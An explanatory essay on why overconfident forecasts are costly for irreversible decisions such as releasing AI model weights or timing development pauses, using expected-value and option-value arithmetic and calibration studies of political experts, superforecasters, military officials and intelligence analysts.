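# Acting on Overconfident Forecasts in High-Stakes AI Decisions

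## Why overconfidence matters more when a decision is irreversible

In forecasting, overconfidence means stating probabilities too close to 0 or 100 percent, or giving ranges that are too narrow. It differs from optimism because an overconfident forecast can also be pessimistic. If a certain kind of disaster happens about half the time, forecasts of 1 percent and 99 percent are equally overconfident. A forecaster is calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70 percent of the claims to which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent probability come true.

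Governments and AI companies rely on forecasts when they decide whether to sell advanced chips abroad, release a model, promise to pause development, or buy computing capacity years before they need it. Many of these choices are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo them, or can do so only with losses comparable to the stakes. For example, a company that has published a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) cannot take them back, because anyone can copy and run them. Often the forecast behind such a choice concerns a lead, an estimated advantage over a rival in votes, months or capability. If the forecast is wrong but the choice is reversible, the decision-maker can notice the error, accept some loss and change course. An irreversible choice doesn't allow this correction, so much more depends on whether the probability was right in the first place.

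### A break-even calculation

Suppose a planner can take an irreversible step that pays only if her side's lead over a rival is real. If the lead holds, the step gains 10 units of whatever she values. If it does not, the step loses 60. Staying put gains and loses nothing. Writing p for the probability that the lead holds, the expected value of the step (its average result over many such decisions) is

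10p − 60(1 − p) = 70p − 60.

This is zero when p is 60/70, or 85.7 percent. Below that figure the step loses on average.

Suppose a step gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 60 if it fails. If a decision-maker's analysts put the chance of success at 90 percent, the expected value is +3, so the step looks worth taking. But if the analysts are overconfident, and the claims they put at 90 percent come true only 70 percent of the time, the expected value is −11, an average loss larger than the possible gain.

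Irreversibility matters here because it makes the loss larger. If the planner could back out on discovering the mistake, she would lose 10 instead of 60, and the break-even probability would fall to 50 percent. The step would then be worth +8 at 90 percent and +4 at 70 percent, so she should take it in either case, even though her analysts would be just as badly calibrated as before.

Forecasters commonly measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. The planner's analysts score 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², which is also 0.25. They would have scored 0.21 by always saying 70 percent. The Brier score doesn't measure the consequences of acting on a forecast, so two forecasts with the same score can lead to different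 losses. If the analysts say 50 percent, the planner doesn't act and loses nothing, but if they say 90 percent, she acts and loses 11 on average.

### What it is worth to wait

Now the planner can also wait, find out for certain whether the lead is real, and take the step only if it is. Waiting lowers her payoff by 6.5 whatever she learns, so its expected value is 10p − 6.5.

| Chance that the lead holds | Act now | Wait, then decide | Never act |
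|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | +3 | +2.5 | 0 |
| 70 percent | −11 | +0.5 | 0 |

A planner who believes the 90 percent forecast acts at once, but she would wait if she knew the true figure was 70 percent. Acting at once loses her 11.5 units on average compared with waiting. The opposite error, believing 70 percent when the true figure is 90, would lose her only half a unit, because she would wait and collect 2.5 units instead of 3.

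Her confidence has made the step look good and finding out look like poor value. At 90 percent, the information would be worth 6 to her before subtracting its price, because she would expect 9 with it and 3 without it. At 70 percent it would be worth 7, because she would expect 7 with it and would otherwise stay put and get nothing. At a price of 6.5, she would therefore buy the information if she were 70 percent confident, but not at 90 percent.

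What it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known is its option value. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in a paper on conservation, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the French economist Claude Henry arrived at it in the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the model in its simplest form. An owner can preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and at the start of the second period the owner learns how much each use will be worth. Writing B(0) for the second-period benefit of land left alone and B(1) for that of developed land, the option value is

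E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]},

where E stands for the average over everything the owner might learn. The left-hand term is the average result of choosing after the news. The right-hand term is the result of settling the matter beforehand on averages alone. The difference can never be negative, since an owner who has the news is always free to ignore it. The planner's 6 and 7 are this same quantity. It owes nothing to timidity either: Fisher pointed out that the result does not depend on risk aversion, so it applies to someone who cares only about averages. He also conceded that replacing uncertain benefits with their averages may seem irrational, and that it had not stopped "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author".

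In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980), Ben Bernanke argued that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain by waiting. The planner's choice follows the same rule. At 90 percent, the cost of waiting is 6.5 and the value of the information is 6, so she should go ahead. At 70 percent, the cost is less than the information's value of 7, so she should wait.

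An irreversible step can still be the right choice. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) defended the original result against a critic who, they argued, had confused the option value with the net benefit of holding off. The net benefit is often negative, even though the option value never is. They quoted the 1974 paper to show that the original claim was only that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", after which one weighs benefits against costs in the usual way.

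The result holds for all-or-nothing choices like the planner's, but economists have since argued about how much further it applies. Several later papers found that the prospect of learning need not favour caution when a decision-maker can choose any amount of investment and benefits do not rise in a straight line. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that these exceptions are special cases and probably unimportant in practice. In the laboratory, Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information before their next choice will take a less irreversible position now. That is mildly encouraging, but overconfident people are sure of the answer more often than they should be, and people who are already sure do not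 expect new information to change much.

### When waiting loses

The case for waiting in the example depends on its cost. If the cost rises from 6.5 to 8, waiting is worth −1 at 70 percent, so the planner should drop the idea altogether. If the cost stays at 6.5 but there is a one in ten chance that the opportunity disappears while she studies it, waiting is worth 0.9 × 7 − 6.5, or −0.2. Losing the opportunity may be as permanent as taking a bad step.

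*Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) describes two kinds of irreversibility in pollution policy. A power company that installs scrubbers on its chimneys cannot recover the money if the pollution proves harmless, which is a reason to wait. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time and a ruined ecosystem may never recover, which is a reason to act early. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis is biased towards adopting the policy if it ignores the sunk cost, and against it if it ignores the lasting damage. Because both acting and waiting can be irreversible, which way to err depends on which would be harder to reverse.

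The case for waiting also depends on information arriving without anyone acting, which doesn't always happen. Fisher and Hanemann gave the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. If only development can provide the information, the case for some development is stronger. They thought this situation was less common than it sounds, because the uncertainty in conservation is usually about environmental damage, which scientists can study without building anything.

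When acting provides information, a small step may be better than either waiting or taking the full step. Suppose the planner takes a tenth of the step, gaining 1 or losing 6, and this reveals whether the lead is real. If it is, she completes the rest. At 70 percent, the plan is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 6 = 5.2, compared with 0.5 for waiting. This assumes that a tenth of the step risks only a tenth of the loss, which is reasonable for oil wells but much less so for a model whose weights anyone can copy.

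Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, present a general model of this trade-off. A firm learns about a new technology both by scaling it up and by letting time pass, and it cannot scale back down. The firm may also care too little about harms to others, or stand to gain too much from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a regulator who does not know how the firm learns gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how much the technology may grow in each period and adjusting the cap as new information comes in. Going slower keeps open the option of stopping later, but it gives up gains whenever the technology turns out to be good.

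The current dispute over whether to delay AI has this form. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes nearly the opposite view. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Counting only the interests of people now alive, who will otherwise age and die, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In the planner's terms, he denies that staying put is worth zero. If it loses 15, then acting at 70 percent (−11) is better than never acting. Waiting to find out would still be better than either, at −4, so the answer depends on how much can be learned and how long it takes. The paper's introduction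 warns that it leaves out important factors, including the reduction of existential risk for its own sake.

People who want to pause AI development for safety research must also decide when to pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares an early pause for learning with a later one of the same length. Knowledge gained early protects more of the development that follows, but some of it goes out of date as models advance. If capability rises by ΔF, a fraction e^(−dΔF) of the knowledge remains useful, where d measures how badly it transfers. With d = ln 2, each unit of progress halves the useful knowledge. Stronger models may also make safety research more productive. If research productivity is constant and all the knowledge transfers, the early pause is best. Otherwise, a later pause can be better, though developers then face the earlier hazards with less protection.

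### How forecasts come to neglect the extremes

A tail outcome is one that is far from what a forecaster expects and that she gives a small probability. Her forecast has thin tails if that probability is too small. The planner's loss of 60 is a tail outcome. How could competent analysts put its probability at 10 percent when it should be 30 percent?

They may have treated errors that move together as if they were independent. Suppose sixteen analysts each estimate the lead in months, their average is three months, and each estimate has a typical error (a standard deviation) of five months. If the errors are independent they largely cancel, and the typical error of the average is 5/√16, or 1.25 months. A lead of three months then looks very safe: on the usual bell curve the chance that it is real is about 99 percent. But analysts read the same reports and share the same assumptions. If the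 correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, the variance of the average of n estimates is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n],

where σ is the typical error of one estimate. With ρ at 0.5, the typical error of the average is about 3.6 months and the chance that the lead is real falls to just under 80 percent. That is below the planner's break-even point. Hiring more analysts hardly helps, because the shared part of the error does not shrink; an unlimited number of them would bring the figure only to about 80 percent. What would help is an estimate from someone who could not be making the same mistake.

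Thin tails also come from forgetting that an argument may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that when experts calculate the risk of a catastrophe, what they supply is the probability given that their reasoning is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The probability that a decision-maker needs is

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

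Suppose experts calculate a one in a million risk of catastrophe, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious flaw, and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes almost one in a million to the total risk. The possibility that it is flawed, which the experts did not include, contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, eleven times the calculated risk.

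One in 1,000 is not too high an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cited a statistical estimate that 0.1 to 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also gave two examples from physics. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and a fisherman died. Before the opening of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, physicists estimated the chance that it would destroy the Earth in one particular way at less than two in a billion per year. The calculation had about thirty steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would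 be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the calculated risk. After the collider had been running for five years, two other researchers found a gap in the safety argument. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, but nobody knew that during those five years.

Very small probability estimates deserve the most suspicion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. If the argument behind such an estimate has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a billion chance of happening if it is, the probability of disaster is about 10⁻¹². This is still tiny, but it is more than 10²⁸ times as high as the probabilities he mentioned.

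For moderate probabilities, the correction is usually too small to matter, as Ord and colleagues acknowledged. It might move 10 percent to 10.001 percent. But this holds only if the argument is unlikely to be flawed and the probability is not close to a threshold where the decision changes. Forecasts of a rival's progress are less secure than published physics. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the planner's 90 percent rests on a bad argument, and that the probability of the lead is 50 percent if it does. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 86 percent. At that probability, acting is worth 0.2 and waiting is worth 2.1, so a drop of four percentage points is enough to change what she should do.

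One objection is that this reasoning forbids everything, since no argument is certain and nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues answered that without a plausible mechanism for the disaster, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause it, so the two risks cancel. The remaining doubt can also be reduced. The later safety case for the Large Hadron Collider gave three arguments against a black-hole disaster, each meant to hold if the ones before it failed. Extra arguments help only to the extent that they do not share a mistake, which is the same problem as with the sixteen analysts. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the objection has little bearing on AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim for AI are far from tiny. This is a fair answer to the charge of worrying about tiny risks, but it does not show whether the claimed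 probabilities are accurate.

There are no repeated trials of superintelligence from which to count failures. *Big Bang, Low Bar* observes that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either, and that when doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to work with rough expert judgment. In harder cases, which analysts call deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Lempert (2025) argued in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that relying on predictions in such conditions can often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. The planner's break-even figure of 85.7 percent is still of some use if the parties agree on the payoffs, because advisers who dispute whether the chance is 60 or 80 percent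 can see that both numbers are below it.

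## How often confident political judgments are wrong

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting predictions from political experts. In an interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he said that when his experts were 90 percent confident of something, it happened about 70 percent of the time. The planner's imaginary analysts were right almost exactly as often at that level of confidence.

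### Twenty years of predictions

Tetlock published the study as *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In its opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, he explains that he thought somebody had to check political predictions because people who judge their own rarely have to admit that they were wrong. For example, supporters of the 2003 invasion of Iraq had predicted that American troops would find weapons of mass destruction. When the troops found none, some supporters replied that the weapons would still turn up, others that Iraq had moved them to Syria, and others that overestimating Saddam Hussein had been the right mistake to make.

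He recruited 284 experts from politics, universities, business and journalism. According to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, he asked them about matters both inside and outside their own fields, and by 2003 he had more than 82,000 predictions. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, a question usually offered three outcomes that covered every possibility. For example, a government might lose ground, hold its position or strengthen it at the next election, or economic growth might be below 1.75 percent, between 1.75 and 3.25 percent, or above 3.25 percent. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10, so a rating of 9 meant a 90 percent probability.

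Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and for discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. A forecaster can have either without the other. Someone who always gives each of three outcomes a one-third probability is perfectly calibrated if each happens a third of the time, but has no discrimination because her forecasts never change. Conversely, an overconfident expert may know a lot about which outcomes are more likely and still state probabilities too extreme to act on.

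Forecasts at the ends of the probability scale matter most for an irreversible decision. About 15 percent of the events to which the experts gave little or no chance happened anyway, and about 27 percent of their "sure things" did not, according to a review of Tetlock's later book, *Superforecasting*. Suppose a government takes an irreversible step because its advisers think a particular disaster has no real chance of happening. If they were wrong as often as these experts, the disaster would happen about one time in seven.

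Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports that a rule predicting the recent past would continue beat the experts, and that more sophisticated statistical models beat them by a wide margin. Tetlock partly explained this in the Knowledge at Wharton interview, saying that people expect too much change in the short run and too little in the long run. A rule that predicts no change avoids the short-run mistake and requires no knowledge of politics.

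The good forecasters differed from the bad in their style of thinking, not in their political opinions or academic schools. Borrowing from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called some experts hedgehogs because they explained most things by one big idea, such as free markets, socialism or environmental collapse, and others foxes because they drew on many smaller ideas and tolerated contradictions among them. Foxes were better at both calibration and discrimination. Hedgehogs had the worst record in the study, as Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner repeated in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011).

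Unfortunately, hedgehogs are more entertaining. Tetlock gave the example of a television producer who picks an expert who is sure that Saudi Arabia will have a fundamentalist coup within a couple of years over one who thinks the government will probably survive but can list forces on both sides. If ministers and executives choose their advisers in even roughly the same way, the advice they get will be more overconfident than expert opinion in general.

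### Experts and chimpanzees

Many people remember the study as proof that experts predict no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Michael Gove, a British politician who campaigned to leave the European Union, cited it in 2016 as a reason to doubt the experts who opposed leaving. Tetlock called this "a somewhat dangerous misreading" in 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*. He said it was dangerous to ignore the experts altogether, but did not claim that they would be right about leaving.

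The average expert barely beat random guessing on Tetlock's questions, but Tetlock had left out questions that experts would find too easy. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), noted that, according to the methodological appendix of Tetlock's book, questions had to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Experts usually consider a question dumb when everyone in their field agrees on the answer. Caplan concluded that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, and that the study provides no evidence about matters on which they have reached a solid consensus. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this was a fine hypothesis and that he hoped someone would test it.

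Caplan later complained on Econlib (2007) that the questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". The format does help a random guesser, who benefits from the knowledge of whoever wrote the answer options. For example, dividing economic growth into three sensible ranges already rules out growth of 40 percent. The experts also did better than undergraduates, as *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) noted, so their knowledge had some value.

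These corrections restore some credit to experts, but they should not reassure a decision-maker much. A president asks for a probability when specialists disagree, which is when Tetlock's experts were most overconfident. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) reports that the experts performed worst on long-term forecasts, often five years or more ahead, and that performance was also worst among people with strong theories who did not feel accountable for their answers.

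### What the Good Judgment Project added

In 2011 IARPA, an agency that funds research for American intelligence services, began a series of larger forecasting tournaments. Tetlock and Mellers entered with the Good Judgment Project, which recruited more than 2,000 people to forecast world events. According to a passage from *Superforecasting* reproduced by Slate Star Codex (2016), the project beat the official control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second, and IARPA dropped the other university teams after two years.

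The project's forecasters were still moderately overconfident overall. Events they gave a 95 percent chance happened about 85 percent of the time, and events they gave an 80 percent chance happened about 75 percent. This is much better than the record of Tetlock's earlier experts, but the questions were different and the time horizons shorter, so the gap does not show that the volunteers were better judges than the professionals.

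The organizers improved on this record partly by identifying the forecasters with the best scores, whom they called superforecasters, and putting them in teams together. They also randomly assigned some forecasters to a one-hour online course in probability and common biases, and those forecasters did significantly better than the ones who did not take it. Mellers and her colleagues (2014) reported that training, teamwork and the elite teams improved both calibration and discrimination, so the gains did not come merely from persuading people to be vaguer.

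The rest of the project's success came from combining forecasts. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues list new algorithms for doing this among its five causes, along with finding talented people, training them, putting them in teams and forming the elite teams. Some of these algorithms made the combined forecast more extreme than the average of the individual forecasts. Tetlock explained to 80,000 Hours why this can help, even though it seems wrong for a group of overconfident people. In his example, several advisers all put a claim at 70 percent, but each relies on different evidence, such as a broken code. Because their evidence differs, the claim is more likely than 70 percent, as most people sense.

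The size of the adjustment depends on how much the advisers' evidence overlaps. Suppose the claim starts at even odds and two well-calibrated advisers with entirely separate evidence each put it at 70 percent. Each adviser's evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the combined odds are 49 to 9, or about 84 percent. If both advisers base their estimates on the same report, the probability is still 70 percent.

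This arithmetic gives far too high a result if the advisers are overconfident. When two independent advisers both say 80 percent, their agreement justifies 94 percent confidence if they are well calibrated. If their claims at 80 percent come true only 55 percent of the time, it justifies only about 60 percent. A leader therefore has to correct each estimate before combining them.

The tournament also led to a popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts who had access to secret information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, originally made a similar claim but was later reworded to say that the project's best method of aggregating forecasts won the comparison. Individual superforecasters may well be very good, but a leader who hires one does not get the pooled judgment of thousands of people.

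### Nearly 2,000 national security officials

The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested people who, unlike Tetlock's experts and the project's volunteers, had the job of advising governments on war. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports surveys of 1,894 officials studying at four military colleges, one each in Canada, Norway and the United States and one run by NATO. The officials came from more than forty NATO allies and partners, and 73 percent were serving military officers. The surveys were part of the curriculum, so in most classes over 90 percent of the students took part.

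Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true. Most were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman collected 63,130 judgments. About 50,000 were percentages, and the rest were phrases such as "almost certain".

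When officials answering in numbers gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true 57 percent of the time. Statements they put at 10 percent were true 32 percent of the time. The officials claimed complete certainty, by answering 0 or 100 percent, 6,835 times, and were wrong in more than a quarter of those cases.

The officials were also right only slightly more often when they expressed more confidence. Statements made with 80 percent confidence were true 55 percent of the time, and those made with 95 percent confidence were true 62 percent of the time. Between those two levels, the stated chance of being wrong fell from 20 to 5 percent, but the actual error rate fell only from 45 to 38 percent.

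The officials' mean Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50 percent to everything. Sixty-eight percent of them scored worse than 0.250, and 16 percent scored worse than 0.335, the average expected from picking percentages at random. The officials could tell which statements were more likely to be true, but they lost this advantage by being too sure. For the statements they put at 90 percent, their average Brier score works out at 0.354. Had they said 57 percent instead, it would have been 0.245. Friedman calculates that 96 percent of the officials would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

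The officials who were most certain tended to have the worst scores in their class. Professional experience seems to have done little to reduce overconfidence, since 775 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, took one of the surveys and were about as overconfident as the officials.

### Two opposite claims that add up to 110 percent

When the officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, they were off by 33 percentage points, but when they gave it a 10 percent chance, they were off by only 22. They seemed more willing to believe a false statement than to reject a true one. However, this could have been due to how Friedman phrased the questions, since a survey with many plausible false statements would make anyone seem too willing to believe them.

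He therefore wrote some questions in two opposite versions and assigned them at random. For example, half of the officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Because the versions contradict each other, the two groups' average answers should add up to 100 percent, or slightly less if a tie is possible. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110 percent on average, and to more than 100 percent on 244 of them. Each official saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves, but each group leaned towards the claim it was given.

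People may find it easier to imagine how a statement could be true than how it could be false, or they may tend to agree with what they read. Either way, officials who ask for the chance that their lead is real will probably get a higher number than if they had asked for the chance that it is not and subtracted the answer from 100.

Friedman gives the example of the aluminium tubes that Iraq imported before the 2003 war. American analysts concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, but they were for conventional rockets, and some of the evidence at the time pointed that way. An analyst asked to estimate the chance of a nuclear programme considers one hypothesis. If she has to divide 100 percent among centrifuges, rockets and anything else, she can raise the probability of centrifuges only by lowering the probability of the other explanations.

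A leader can use the same test on his own staff. Suppose one team puts an operation's chance of success at 75 percent, and a separate team, asked only about failure, puts the chance of failure at 45 percent. The two add up to 120 percent. Scaling them to total 100 gives a 62.5 percent chance of success, and the 20 extra points are a sign that the first team's figure depends partly on being asked about success rather than failure. The test only works if the teams don't confer, because otherwise they will make the numbers add up.

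### Intelligence analysts who were not confident enough

The best evidence from real intelligence work suggests that correcting for overconfidence by moving every estimate towards 50 percent would sometimes make forecasts worse. Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts wrote between 2005 and 2011 for the Middle East and Africa division of the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. The analysts had given numerical probabilities in internal drafts. A typical forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Two outside experts then judged what had happened.

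In 94 percent of cases the forecast was on the right side of 50 percent. The mean Brier score was 0.074, which one can split into three parts:

Brier score = ō(1 − ō) − (1/N) Σ Nₖ(ōₖ − ō)² + (1/N) Σ Nₖ(fₖ − ōₖ)².

N is the number of forecasts, ō is the share of all forecast events that happened, Nₖ is the number of forecasts that gave probability fₖ, and ōₖ is the share of the events in those forecasts that happened. The first term is the score someone would get by always stating the overall frequency. The second is the credit for discrimination, and the third is the penalty for poor calibration. For the Canadians the sum was 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016. They earned about three quarters of the largest possible credit for discrimination, compared with about a fifth for the best of Tetlock's experts.

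The small penalty came mostly from underconfidence. When the analysts thought something likely, it was even likelier than they said. To correct this, Mandel and Barnes replaced each probability f with

fᵃ / [fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ],

which pushes forecasts away from 50 percent when a is greater than 1. The best value of a was 2.2, which turns 75 percent into about 92 percent and 90 percent into about 99 percent. The correction cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2.

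Mandel and Barnes warned other agencies not to copy the formula, which moves forecasts away from 50 percent, without studying their own forecasts first. For the officials Friedman studied, it would turn claims they were 90 percent sure of into near certainties, although barely more than half of those claims were true. Friedman's results would suggest moving the Canadian forecasts towards 50 percent, which would also be a mistake.

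The Canadians were so different because their forecasts were part of their job. A manager reviewed each one, and the analysts usually consulted other specialists and officials while drafting. They also knew they would have to defend what they wrote to sceptical readers. They were more underconfident on harder questions, which usually make people more overconfident, and on questions that mattered more for policy. This pattern looks like deliberate caution.

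Another explanation is that the questions were easy. Tetlock and Mellers noted that 96 percent of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year and that over half had Brier scores of 0 or 0.01, which is close to perfect. They compared this to predicting the weather in Phoenix, where it rarely changes, rather than in St. Louis. Experts had rated some of the questions as harder, but only after the events, when it is difficult to remember what made a question hard. The best teams in the Good Judgment Project achieved similar Brier scores on questions with similar time horizons.

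Some of the Canadian forecasts were not clear enough to score. Outside experts could not give a definite verdict on about 20 percent of the numerical forecasts, and others had no number because the analyst had written something like "could" or "might". Treating the vague forecasts as 50 percent raises the mean Brier score only to 0.097, so leaving them out doesn't explain the result. Mandel and Barnes later examined a larger set in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* and again found good calibration with some underconfidence. The reports' main conclusions, which presumably cover the more difficult issues, were as accurate as the rest. This weakens the objection that the questions were easy but doesn't settle the matter, because nobody gave the same questions to Tetlock's experts.

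The American evidence is more limited and more mixed. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) studied forecasts expressed in words, so they had analysts read each one and estimate the probability it implied. According to Friedman's summary, the 99 forecasts were overconfident in some areas, underconfident in others and poorly calibrated overall. Friedman also describes political scientist Nicholas Miller's study of 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in American National Intelligence Estimates, the intelligence agencies' formal joint assessments. The early judgments were quite overconfident, but the judgments improved over time.

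*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organizations do not track their accuracy and so do not know which biases they have.

### How far Friedman's result reaches

The officials in Friedman's study answered quickly, with nothing at stake, and were told not to look anything up. About 96 percent of their judgments concerned present facts. A government deciding whether to start a war has weeks of staff work, intelligence reports and people whose job is to object. Friedman accepts this limit and describes his results as measuring intuition.

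Friedman argues that intuition matters anyway. First impressions influence the analysis that follows, and groups do not always correct their members' errors, especially when everyone starts with similar views. Leaders sometimes skip staff work or have no time for it. Friedman cites the George W. Bush administration, whose senior members went to war in Iraq assuming that American forces could easily stabilize the country afterwards, and made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks. This is a serious example of an irreversible decision based on a hunch, but we cannot tell from one example how often this happens.

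The officials were even more overconfident on the roughly 2,500 judgments that were forecasts, so the reliance on factual questions is less of a problem than it may seem. This doesn't show that the future is harder to judge, as Friedman notes, since the forecasting questions may just have been more difficult. The use of percentages didn't cause the overconfidence either. When officials chose from a list of standard phrases instead, the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 percent of the time. They were wrong less often about statements they gave a "remote chance", 12 percent of which were true.

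The choice of questions is a more serious limit. People usually look overconfident on hard or surprising questions, and the same people may look underconfident on easy ones. Friedman found overconfidence in every class and almost every group of questions he examined, but he and the colleges chose all of the questions. We therefore cannot assume that his figure of 57 percent applies to every official on every subject.

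The form of a question can determine whether the same people are overconfident or underconfident about the same subject. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel (2024) tested 70 Canadian analysts on the populations of large cities. In one task, the analysts judged whether one city was larger than another and stated their confidence. In the other, they gave a range that they were 90 percent sure contained a city's population. The researchers expected overconfidence on both tasks because nobody would hold the analysts accountable for their answers, but the analysts were underconfident on the comparisons and badly overconfident on the ranges.

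### What training changes

In some of Friedman's surveys, a random group of officials first spent about two minutes reading an explanation, with the calibration curve, that almost everyone in earlier classes had been too certain. Their mean Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had not read it.

This is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, and the random assignment makes it hard to dispute that the reading caused it. But the trained officials still did worse than a person answering 50 percent every time. Greater caution accounts for 91 percent of the gain, and it helped because nearly everyone in this survey was overconfident.

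Kelly and Mandel studied analysts who took a three-to-four-hour commercial course. The analysts practised on general knowledge questions, got feedback, and learned to imagine that an answer was wrong and explain why. Afterwards, their ranges were much better calibrated, but on the comparisons, where they had already been underconfident, they became more so.

After the course, the analysts still gave ranges that were too narrow, but they had become underconfident in their comparisons. These opposite errors nearly cancelled out, so the analysts' average overconfidence across the two tasks fell from 21 percentage points to 1. An agency that looked only at this average would wrongly think its analysts were almost perfect. Analysts who improved most on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had made people less confident without making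 them better at knowing when they were right.

Mandel and Tetlock (2018) worried in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that blanket warnings about overconfidence would only make analysts hedge more, leaving decision-makers with less information. An analyst who has good grounds for 95 percent confidence but reports 70 may cause a government to pass up something worth doing. Still, the planner stood to lose far more from an overconfident forecast than from an underconfident one, and Mandel and Barnes likewise thought that overconfidence in intelligence will usually do more harm.

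### What a leader may infer from "90 percent"

An adviser's "90 percent" has meant very different things in different settings.

| Who made the claim | Stated probability | Share that came true | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's experts | 90 percent | About 70 percent | Contested questions, often years ahead; anonymous |
| Good Judgment Project forecasters | 95 percent | About 85 percent | Scored forecasts, mostly within a year |
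| Friedman's officials | 90 percent | 57 percent | Quick survey answers, mostly about present facts |
| Canadian intelligence analysts | 90 percent | About 99 percent, on the fitted correction | Reviewed by managers, mostly within a year |

Only the Canadian analysts' figure exceeds the planner's break-even probability of 85.7 percent. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project are right slightly less often than that, even when they say 95 percent. So before a leader acts on an adviser's estimate, she needs to find out which of these groups he most resembles. If he is answering off the top of his head, or predicting something contested several years away, 60 to 70 percent is a more reasonable starting point than 90. Friedman advises treating a likely outcome as closer to 60 percent. If the estimate comes from a unit that reviews its forecasts, makes them over short periods and has scored them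 in the past, she should adjust the figure to match the unit's record, even when this means raising it.

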